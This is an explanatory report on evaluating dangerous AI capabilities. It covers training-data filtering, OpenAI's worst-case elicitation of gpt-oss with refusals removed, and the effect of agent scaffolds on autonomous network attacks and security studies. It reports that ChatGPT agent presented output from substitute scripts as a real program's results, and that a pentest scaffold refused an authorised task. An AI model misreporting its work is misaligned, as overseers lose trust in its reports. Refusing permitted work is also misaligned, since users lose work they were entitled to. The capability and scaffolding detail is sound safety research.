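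If the objection holds, filtering can also achieve less. If a fact is so easy to find that a model with search adds nothing, an unfiltered model that recalls it from memory adds little either, so removing it from the training data gives little protection. Filtering should make the most difference for knowledge that is hard to find or scattered over many sources, which a model can absorb in training but a single search will not return. The open-book test is least informative about that kind of knowledge, because for every question the model was given one short passage containing the answer.

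In a component-based risk argument, a closed-book score near chance supports the claim that a model does not know something. To support the claim that the deployed system cannot use that knowledge, a developer would also need an open-book score, or a reason to think that no suitable source is within reach. O'Brien and colleagues present their work as a step towards inability arguments for models that developers keep on their own servers, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that online retrieval limits the guarantees that any change to training can provide on its own.

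### Sources for trusted users

Much of the removed knowledge has legitimate uses, such as vaccine research, and the same result could help keep it available for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and keep the removed knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. Everyone else would get the same model without the database. This would work only for models on the company's own servers, since the company has to control which users reach the database.

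Locking the database would also restrict only what people cannot get elsewhere. The abstracts in the experiment came from published papers, which people could still read. The lock would protect more if the database held unpublished material, or if collecting and organising the papers was the difficult part.

Other researchers have proposed restoring the knowledge inside the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, imagine a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could make the capable model by training the filtered one further on the missing text.

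*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the need for two models. It adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field and directs most of what the model learns from that field's text into that module. Switching a module off gives roughly the model that filtering out that field's text would have produced. The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. One training run produced a set of models that would have required five runs with filtering.

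If EleutherAI is right that models do best with both memory and a source, a module or a full model should serve a trusted biologist better than a database. Either one restores what the model learned from thousands of documents together, while a database returns a few passages at a time. But Roland and colleagues scored their models mainly on how well they predicted text in each field, which is quite different from doing a biologist's work.

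### Small models, short questions and later filtering work

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering. The models handled only text and had no training as chat assistants. Every question was short, factual and multiple-choice, and none required the models to plan, combine several papers or carry a result from one step to the next. The experiment therefore shows that a source can replace missing recall, but it didn't test whether a source can replace the deeper familiarity that a person or model needs to apply a method to a new case.

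Later studies have mostly measured how well filtering removes knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which came out in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, describes an experiment at Anthropic covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, and preserved useful abilities. The questions and models differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so this smaller effect does not show that Anthropic's filter was worse.

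Rathi and Radford's study, from early 2026, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire news article, even if only one sentence is sensitive. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology knowledge. They measured the loss by estimating how little computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, document filtering was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30, and the best form of token filtering by a factor of more than 7,000. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

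The effect grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found the same for both filtering and their modules, on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These results are some evidence against the worry that *Deep Ignorance* worked only because its models were small.

Rathi and Radford nevertheless think the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that a search tool retrieves. Even then, they argue, filtering would help, because the model would have to work through the problem at length in its written reasoning, which would give monitoring software more to detect. This is a good reason to filter the training data of a model that its developer monitors, but it does not apply to a downloaded model running on someone else's computer.

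A reader of O'Brien's summary of the work, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, suggested that a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science, without any source, and that preventing this would require damaging the abilities that make the model useful. A closed-book test of recall could miss this risk, because the model would supply the missing component by reasoning. Experiments on models as weak as those in *Deep Ignorance* provide little evidence about this possibility.

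Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list as an unsolved question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. They report mixed results from filtering so far, including a study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science than on niche topics within them. They also doubt how far it extends to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so filtering out what helps attackers may also remove what helps defenders.

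## Web browsing and the decision to release OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A developer cannot recall such models or monitor their use, so OpenAI had to work out beforehand how dangerous other people could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained test versions of the larger model to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, gave them tools, and looked at what they still could not do. These models had to search the web for sources, whereas the experimenters in *Deep Ignorance* gave the model the right one.

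### The test versions and the threshold

The researchers made two test versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters. They gave each version more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. One version trained on biology questions with a web browser, and the other on 264 CTF challenges with a browser and a terminal for running commands. OpenAI did not release either version.

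The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how to train models, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Some of the biology datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has. If the model still fails at a task after this much elicitation, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure by the ordinary release would be.

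The researchers wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats, meaning help beyond what they could manage without it. But no novices took part in the tests. The models worked alone on four sets of questions, and the researchers compared their scores with those of PhD scientists. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives most of the baselines.

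| Test | What it asks | Expert baseline | Biology test version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | How to correct an error in a published laboratory protocol | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
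| TroubleshootingBench | How to correct an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

An expert at the 80th percentile did better than about four-fifths of the group. The consensus score is what the experts would have got if they had all given the group's most common answer to each question.

The main model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither test version reached High. According to the model card, the model's shortcomings in biology were that it was not good enough at finding errors in complex protocols and that it handles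 only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on looking at things.

### Where browsing helped in biology

OpenAI's researchers trained the biology version to search well because the company's earlier tests had shown that browsing substantially raises biology scores. They attribute most of this version's improvement to browsing and to removing its refusals.

How much tools help depends on the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of specialist questions, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools and 19.0% with them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 80.1% without tools and 80.9% with them.

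SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code, show the same contrast within biology. OpenAI launched the product a few weeks before gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, SecureBio chose ten questions that required a thorough literature search, some of them answered in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, and there were only ten. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, would score four or more about one time in twenty. On 15 hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent failed just as o3 had.

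Search could find papers for the agent, but the relevant paper may not explain why a particular experiment failed.

A model that has a search tool also may not use it well. Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On the questions SecureBio was then asking, it scored below o3. On another task, it could not install a specialist program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results.

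The models also had restricted web access in the browsing tests. ProtocolQA asks about published protocols, so a model could find the error by looking up the original. The researchers blocked certain sites so that the test would measure error-finding instead of lookup. As a result, the scores don't quite measure how well a model would do with ordinary web access.

### Majority voting

The researchers also tried majority voting, in which several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer is used. On the tacit-knowledge questions, adding more copies did not improve the results.

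Voting corrects a model's occasional mistakes but not the ones it usually makes. A large vote will almost always be right on a question the model answers correctly 80% of the time, and almost always wrong on one where it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, the model would score about 50% with or without voting. Voting also wouldn't help a model that gives the same answer every time.

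Pooling answers did help the human experts, whose consensus scored 80%, compared with 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile. Different people have worked in different laboratories and made different mistakes, so their errors partly cancel out, whereas copies of one model learned from the same data and probably share the same gaps. The null result is therefore good evidence about copies of a single model, but weak evidence about multi-agent setups whose members differ.

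### Where tools did little in cyber

Browsing made almost no difference to the cyber version. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. If both figures refer to all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts where the model tried it. Here too the researchers had blocked every site they knew to contain solutions, which also blocked the other material on those sites.

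The main reason seems to be that the model rarely lacked facts. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from a lack of general skill as an agent. Looking things up does not help with these failures, in which the model wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, made too little use of hints or abandoned promising approaches too early.

On professional-level CTFs, the cyber version scored three points below o3, and its gain over the ordinary model was within the margin of error. The researchers then tried other ways to raise the scores, such as having the model learn from another model's successful attempts, or having it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, and that other researchers have got better results from scaffolds that track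 progress and delegate work to other agents. Their result therefore does not show that scaffolding in general is of little use.

Repeated attempts are more promising in a CTF than in a biology quiz, because the hidden string shows which attempt succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimated the benefit with the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance for a single attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. When α is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the ordinary formula for retries. Suppose p is 5% and α is 0.5. Then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, and the chance of success is about 40% instead of more than 99%. From the scores they had measured, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They thought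 that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, but would probably deter one who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The hardest cyber tests were five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0% without help. The two accounts of the tests differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even when given a rough plan as a hint.

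The earlier tests of ChatGPT agent included more help. On two ranges, o3, o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) and ChatGPT agent all failed when given a rough plan but succeeded with high accuracy when the testers supplied part of the solution as code. Goemans and colleagues' template calls for this kind of measurement.

### One test that carried much of the weight

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and published its account in October 2025. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the model was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft, although METR says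 its conclusions did not change.

METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. ProtocolQA was the exception, so it seemed especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High. The count is three only if the tacit knowledge evaluation uses the 63% baseline, because o3 did not beat the 80% one.

An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also gave the biology version extra training on protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, and added TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote down procedures they had used and then introduced mistakes. The biology version still fell short of the experts on both tests. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept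 it as a "required component" of the assessment, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

If a model fails several unrelated tests, the conclusion holds even if one test is faulty, but when only one gap remains, the classification depends entirely on the test that found it. Suppose each failed test has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that two independent failures are both misleading is then 4%. TroubleshootingBench supplied a second failure, but it measures nearly the same skill in nearly the same way, so the chance that both are misleading would be between 4% and 20%.

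Sampling error also makes the comparison with experts uncertain. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly nine points in either direction, and the baseline comes from only 19 scientists. A model that scored a few points below the baseline might be as good as the experts.

A single missing skill can also make progress look more sudden than it is. A model may stay in the same class for years while improving at everything else, then move up after a small improvement on the one test it still fails.

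Even a perfect measurement of the gap on ProtocolQA would not show how much the model helps novices. Its other strengths may be of little use to them without an expert's ability to find errors, since a novice with a faulty protocol could waste months. OpenAI's tests did not check this, because they included no people or laboratory work.

### Thresholds that outsiders could not see

METR had also asked for clear criteria for High capability, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed before the results came in. It did not share them or explain how it had registered them.

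This matters more when so much depends on one test. An outsider cannot tell whether the threshold on ProtocolQA was 42% or 54%, or whether failing that test alone was enough to keep a model below High. Wallace and colleagues also describe the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but the model card describes it as the consensus of the experts.

Test scores alone did not determine how OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent. In July 2025 OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology, a decision it called precautionary. Its *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on OpenAI's tests, reports that the agent performed much like o3 on the company's dangerous-capability evaluations. SecureBio's finding that the agent was better at combining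 several sources is a plausible reason for caution. OpenAI could also be cautious more easily with ChatGPT agent because it could add safeguards on its own servers, whereas a High classification for an open-weight model would have called the release itself into question.

There is a case for some discretion, because tests go out of date. METR accepts that fixed thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests. It suggests that developers could update their thresholds but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. That would keep most of the flexibility while preventing a company from changing a threshold after seeing the results. OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a biology model it classed as High, gives numerical thresholds for two newer design tests. OpenAI set one at 50% correct, reasoning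 that a single step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project.

### Rival models without the same tools

OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. The researchers compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

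The comparison was uneven because the biology version of gpt-oss had special training and a browser, while the rivals generally had neither. DeepSeek R1 was a partial exception. The researchers used a Perplexity search product, apparently built on R1, to estimate what browsing would add, and SecureBio tested R1 with a browser. In SecureBio's tests, the biology version of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1, though OpenAI says R1's browsing setup introduced some uncertainty.

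This unevenness mostly doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion, because equal tools would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition. But it also means that nobody had measured what the existing models could do at their best. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that gpt-oss added little risk than that the total risk was low.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide gradual change. If each new open-weight model is three points better than the last, no single release looks important, but five releases add 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High capability without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

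### Open-weight models in 2026

Within a year, open-weight models had gained much of the agentic skill that gpt-oss lacked. The UK AI Security Institute tested two newer ones in mid-2026 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

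One of AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. As Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had completed it before that spring, when Anthropic's Mythos finished three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before stalling. The network had no active defenders. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked cyber skills or because they could not sustain a long task. It thinks its setup slightly understated what the open models could do.

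Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, got further on long tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2, which had not solved any challenge in one of the company's test suites. Kimi K3 kept track of its progress, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. A lack of similar skills had held gpt-oss back. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set of challenges but had no verified solutions.

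The gap between open and closed models has narrowed in biology too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks, and that the model refused none of the hazardous tasks. Z.ai published no safety framework for it. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating its new closed models as High in both fields, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

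The weights of gpt-oss have not changed, but people can now run them with software that did not exist when OpenAI tested them. Buhl and colleagues suggested a one-year margin for such improvements, and that year has passed. OpenAI could repeat its tests with the newer software, but it could not withdraw the weights if the model did much better.

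## Toolkits and teams of agents in network security tests

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's cybersecurity failures to a lack of general skill as an agent, but they tried only simple scaffolds. Other researchers have built more elaborate ones for *penetration testing*, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Several ran the same model in different scaffolds, which is the most direct way to see how much the surrounding software contributes.

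### A toolkit for simulated networks

In January 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic published the first version of a study of attacks that pass through many computers. Real intruders often have to work this way because the first machine they reach seldom holds what they want. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Anthropic reported that no model completed an attack by itself, and that only Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out even one file. With a toolkit called Incalmo, the models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

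Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model decides in broad terms what to do next, and Incalmo turns that decision into correct low-level actions. Most of Incalmo is conventional code that doesn't use a language model. Security specialists therefore supplied the missing component by putting their know-how into a program, which is much easier to pass on than their time.

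*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, compared Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the toolkit on 40 simulated networks. Without it, the model used an ordinary command line and a prompt that the researchers had written with an expert's help. Each setup had five tries at each network, and a try succeeded if the model reached at least one critical file or machine.

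| | With the toolkit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five tries | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| Five successes in five tries | 28 networks | 0 networks |
| Every critical target reached | 9 networks | 0 networks |

The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The last row is much lower than the first partly because the model sometimes stopped after reaching one target.

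The researchers also compared ten models on ten of the networks. With the toolkit, every model succeeded on at least six. Between them, the small models with the toolkit succeeded on nine networks, and the large models without it on two. Anyone who tested only the best large models without the toolkit would have badly underestimated what a small model could do with it.

These networks had no defenders, and every weakness in them was already publicly known. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new tools.

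### Which skill was missing

Poor execution was only part of why the models failed without the toolkit. In logs from the best setup without it, between 47% and 90% of the model's actions were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and network. The models also carried out some of the relevant tasks incorrectly, and the record of earlier steps grew so long that they probably lost track of the plan. The toolkit therefore both corrected faulty commands and spared the model details that had been distracting it.

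Singer and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the toolkit. In one version, the models could still use ready-made small actions but had to combine them into larger tasks themselves. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Evidently, the models also had trouble combining correct actions into a finished stage of the work.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over the five jobs that conventional software had been doing. It failed on all three networks tested when it did all five jobs, but when it did only one and the software did the rest, it could succeed on all three, depending on which job it had. A model that does each of five independent jobs correctly 70% of the time will complete all five only 17% of the time, so a model can score zero on the whole task even if it is fairly good at every part. The researchers allowed the model ten steps per job to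 limit costs, so it might have done better with more.

### One model in several agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a university's real network of about 8,000 computers instead of a simulation. The researchers paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses and ran several AI agents on the same network. One was their own multi-agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other model instances, with up to eight working at once in this study. A separate part of the system checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers scored findings for technical difficulty and severity.

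Four of the scaffolds they tried with GPT-5 attempted the task:

| Scaffold | Total score | Share of findings that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 55% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 38.6 | 57% |
| CyAgent, a single security agent | 19.4 | 80% |
| Incalmo | 0 | No findings |

The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five of them, Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none. (A fifth scaffold, MAPTA, refused the task, so its lack of findings says nothing about its skill.)

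Incalmo made no difference in this test, although it had made an enormous difference on the simulated networks. According to Lin and colleagues, it stalled early because its set of tasks was too rigid. It also accepted only a description of the target, while most of the other agents received full instructions. Even so, its results show that a component that supplies what a model lacks in one study may not work under other conditions.

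The advantage of ARTEMIS depended on the test too. On Cybench, a set of CTFs, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the live network, its score was almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. The researchers had not expected much gain on the CTFs, because ARTEMIS adds no knowledge of security. It helps a model plan and keep working, which matters less in a short exercise on one computer.

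This is a problem for Goemans and colleagues' template, which relies on CTFs and asks testers to improve their scaffolds until further work brings little gain. Testers could reach that point on CTFs without learning that a different scaffold would help a lot on longer tasks.

The study cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while the researchers counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, so some of ARTEMIS's advantage may have come from running longer. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the people who built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring system.

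A second version of ARTEMIS used a mixture of models from three companies and scored 95.2, higher than nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour in model fees, compared with $18 for the version that used only GPT-5. Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional costs about $60 an hour. The model fees don't include the time of the researcher who watched the agents at all times in case they damaged something.

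Both versions of ARTEMIS still had several weaknesses. Invalid findings made up 18% of the mixed version's submissions and 45% of those from the GPT-5 version, while eight of the ten professionals submitted none. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious vulnerability that eight professionals found. It tended to report a minor problem and move on, when the best professionals would have looked further.

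The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed. With some level of hint, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. The models in the Incalmo study, by contrast, had needed help carrying out the work. The models in both studies could fairly be described as lacking hacking skill, but they lacked different skills and needed different kinds of help.

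### What a division of labour adds

Dividing a task among several agents can also create problems. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested three penetration-testing systems that split the work among modules. The systems completed 25.9%, 41.2% and 52.1% of the subtasks. Some agents repeated work they had already finished, or failed to use what another module had discovered. Losses at handover like these reduced the chance of success in the clock example.

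The researchers tried adding five functions: shared memory, messages between modules, checks on whether an action was needed, replanning after failures, and monitoring of live events. The weakest and strongest systems gained most from replanning, by 27 and 20 percentage points respectively. The middle one gained most from messages between modules, by 16 points.

For each of the three systems, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Gains measured separately would normally overlap, since shared memory and better messages can prevent the same mistake. The five gains look more like shares of each system's failures than independent effects. They are reasonable evidence that poor coordination caused many failures, but weak evidence of how much any one function would achieve alone.

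Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, asked whether specialised security systems do better than an ordinary coding agent with the same model. They ran Codex twice on 104 web security exercises and compared its results with the published scores of two specialised systems.

| Model | Codex, average of two runs | Codex, solved in either run | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
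| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | No matched score |

In a single run, the specialised systems were ahead by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points, but the ordinary agent overtook both when it was run a second time. This comparison is fair for CTFs. On a live network, however, somebody would have to sort the real findings from the false ones.

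Two runs of Codex with GPT-5 also cost roughly two and a half times as much as MAPTA, since each run cost about $0.27 per exercise and MAPTA cost about $0.21. Most of the waste came from exercises the agent could not solve, because a failed attempt cost over three times as much as a successful one. A specialised system may be valuable partly because it wastes less effort on failed attempts.

The choice of ordinary agent mattered as much as specialisation. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 exercises in each run, while another coding agent, Pi, solved 58 and then 46. A developer who used Pi rather than Codex as the "no scaffold" baseline would have credited a specialised system with a much larger gain. When the researchers added security advice to Codex's instructions, both versions they tried solved fewer exercises on average and cost more.

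The gaps of 5 to 10 points are approximate because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems, and the budgets and some details of the exercises differed. These gaps are far smaller than the gap between 3 and 37 networks in the Incalmo study, probably because an ordinary coding agent can already write and run the small programs that most web exercises require.

### The UK government's trials on its own code

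The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of trials in 2026 in which teams from nine UK government organisations used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the government's public code. The teams could build whatever tools they liked. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model fees. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses.

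One team passed each body of code through six model stages, each challenging the previous stage's results, and a person then checked every line. Another ran conventional scanning tools first and had models investigate the leads. The centre concluded that this kind of structure mattered most and the choice of model less, since many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. The best findings still depended heavily on experts, who broke the problem down and understood the wider context.

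The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience when it looked for faults in its own cloud systems. AISI reports that the methods its staff put more work into gave more conclusive results.

The government's account is useful because it concerns real code, but it does not describe a controlled experiment. It gives no separate results for each model or pipeline, so the claim that structure mattered more is based on the participants' judgement and AISI's other research. The 407 findings include some that the organisations already knew about and had protected against. Dividing £13,000 by 407 gives about £32 per finding, but that leaves out the experts' time, which the centre considered essential.

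Companies that sell security tools make the same argument more strongly. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that the value comes from the workflow, including choosing targets and checking results, and that no single frontier model is necessary. AISLE sells such a workflow, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

A test by another vendor, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, suggests why the conclusion may be partly right. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 found a known bug in one of eight attempts when it had to work out which function (a small unit of a program) contained the bug. When the testers gave it only the relevant function, it matched the best frontier models in six of eight attempts. Finding the right place to look may be most of the work, and once somebody has done that, a cheaper model can look as good as an expensive one.

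### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Critics could reply that all these scaffolds are temporary. On this view, Incalmo made up for skills that models lacked in early 2025, and training has been closing that gap since.

Anthropic's own later tests support this to some extent. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company tested models on the simulated networks again, but without the Incalmo toolkit, because its models had improved. With only standard tools, models had some success on four networks and none on five. One of the four simulated the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had completed that simulation with the toolkit but given up without it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit in two of five trials, and Anthropic found that it could already supply technical details that the older model had got from the toolkit.

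Anthropic took this as a sign that specialised harnesses become less necessary as models improve. But it also argued that the failures on the other five networks showed a "critical gap" that significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. This is a component-based risk argument, but the toolkit already supplied the missing component. With it, older and smaller models had succeeded on nearly all the networks in the original set. The five failures were therefore good evidence about what Sonnet 4.5 could do alone, but weak evidence that attacks on such networks were infeasible. Anthropic had better reasons for limited concern, including specialists' reports that the model could not carry out advanced operations and its near-zero scores on the hardest CTFs.

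There is another explanation for the usefulness of scaffolds, which is that they amplify whatever a model can already do. A better model would then gain as much from a good scaffold as a weaker one, or more. To find out which explanation is right, researchers need to measure the gain from the same scaffold for each model m:

G(m) = score with the scaffold − score without it.

G should shrink towards zero as models improve if scaffolds only supply skills that models lack, but hold steady or grow if scaffolds amplify the ability models already have. Anthropic's later test cannot show which is right, because it ran the newer model only without the toolkit.

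The tasks must also remain difficult for the newer model. In Dhakal and colleagues' comparison, the advantage of the specialised systems fell from 9.6 points with GPT-5 to 5.2 with GPT-5.2, but this is weak support for the gap-filling explanation because the plain agent had fewer failures left to correct. As a share of the plain agent's shortfall from a perfect score, the advantage barely changed, from 29% to 26%. The two comparisons also used different specialised systems. With GPT-5.5 the plain agent scored 92.3%, so no scaffold could have added more than 7.7 points, whichever explanation is right.

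The experiment closest to the one required comes from outside cybersecurity. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports tests of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The researchers publicly committed to their predictions in advance, including that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results contradicted this prediction on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, gained the most from structured scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved its accuracy by as much as 28 points. The predicted pattern appeared only on the easier questions, and only in part of the data.

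That is fairly strong evidence against a general rule that scaffolds become less important, though it does not show that teams of agents are always better. On the harder questions, a multi-agent scaffold beat a simple one for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benefit seemed to depend more on which company made the model than on how capable it was.

Both explanations are probably right about different parts of a scaffold. Training can replace stored technical knowledge, as it apparently did for Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax simulation. It is less clear whether training can replace extra working time, several agents in parallel or an independent check on the results, because a stronger model can use these to attempt larger tasks. Singer and colleagues' method of removing one part at a time could separate the two cases. If removing a part that an older model needed doesn't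 worsen a newer model's results, on tasks that are still hard for the newer model, training has replaced that part.

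## RAND's trial of people with chatbots, and its re-test with an agent

Tests of toolkits and agent teams mostly measure what software can do by itself. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of how much ordinary chat models help people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues reported in May 2026, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, that the models had helped only a little. A month later, members of the same team reported that an AI agent had solved all the trial's challenges with almost no human help.

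### The trial

RAND ran a trial between September 2025 and January 2026 in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges on practice systems. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. RAND gave half of them, chosen at random, access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains of varying difficulty, and participants had eight hours to work on the harder ones.

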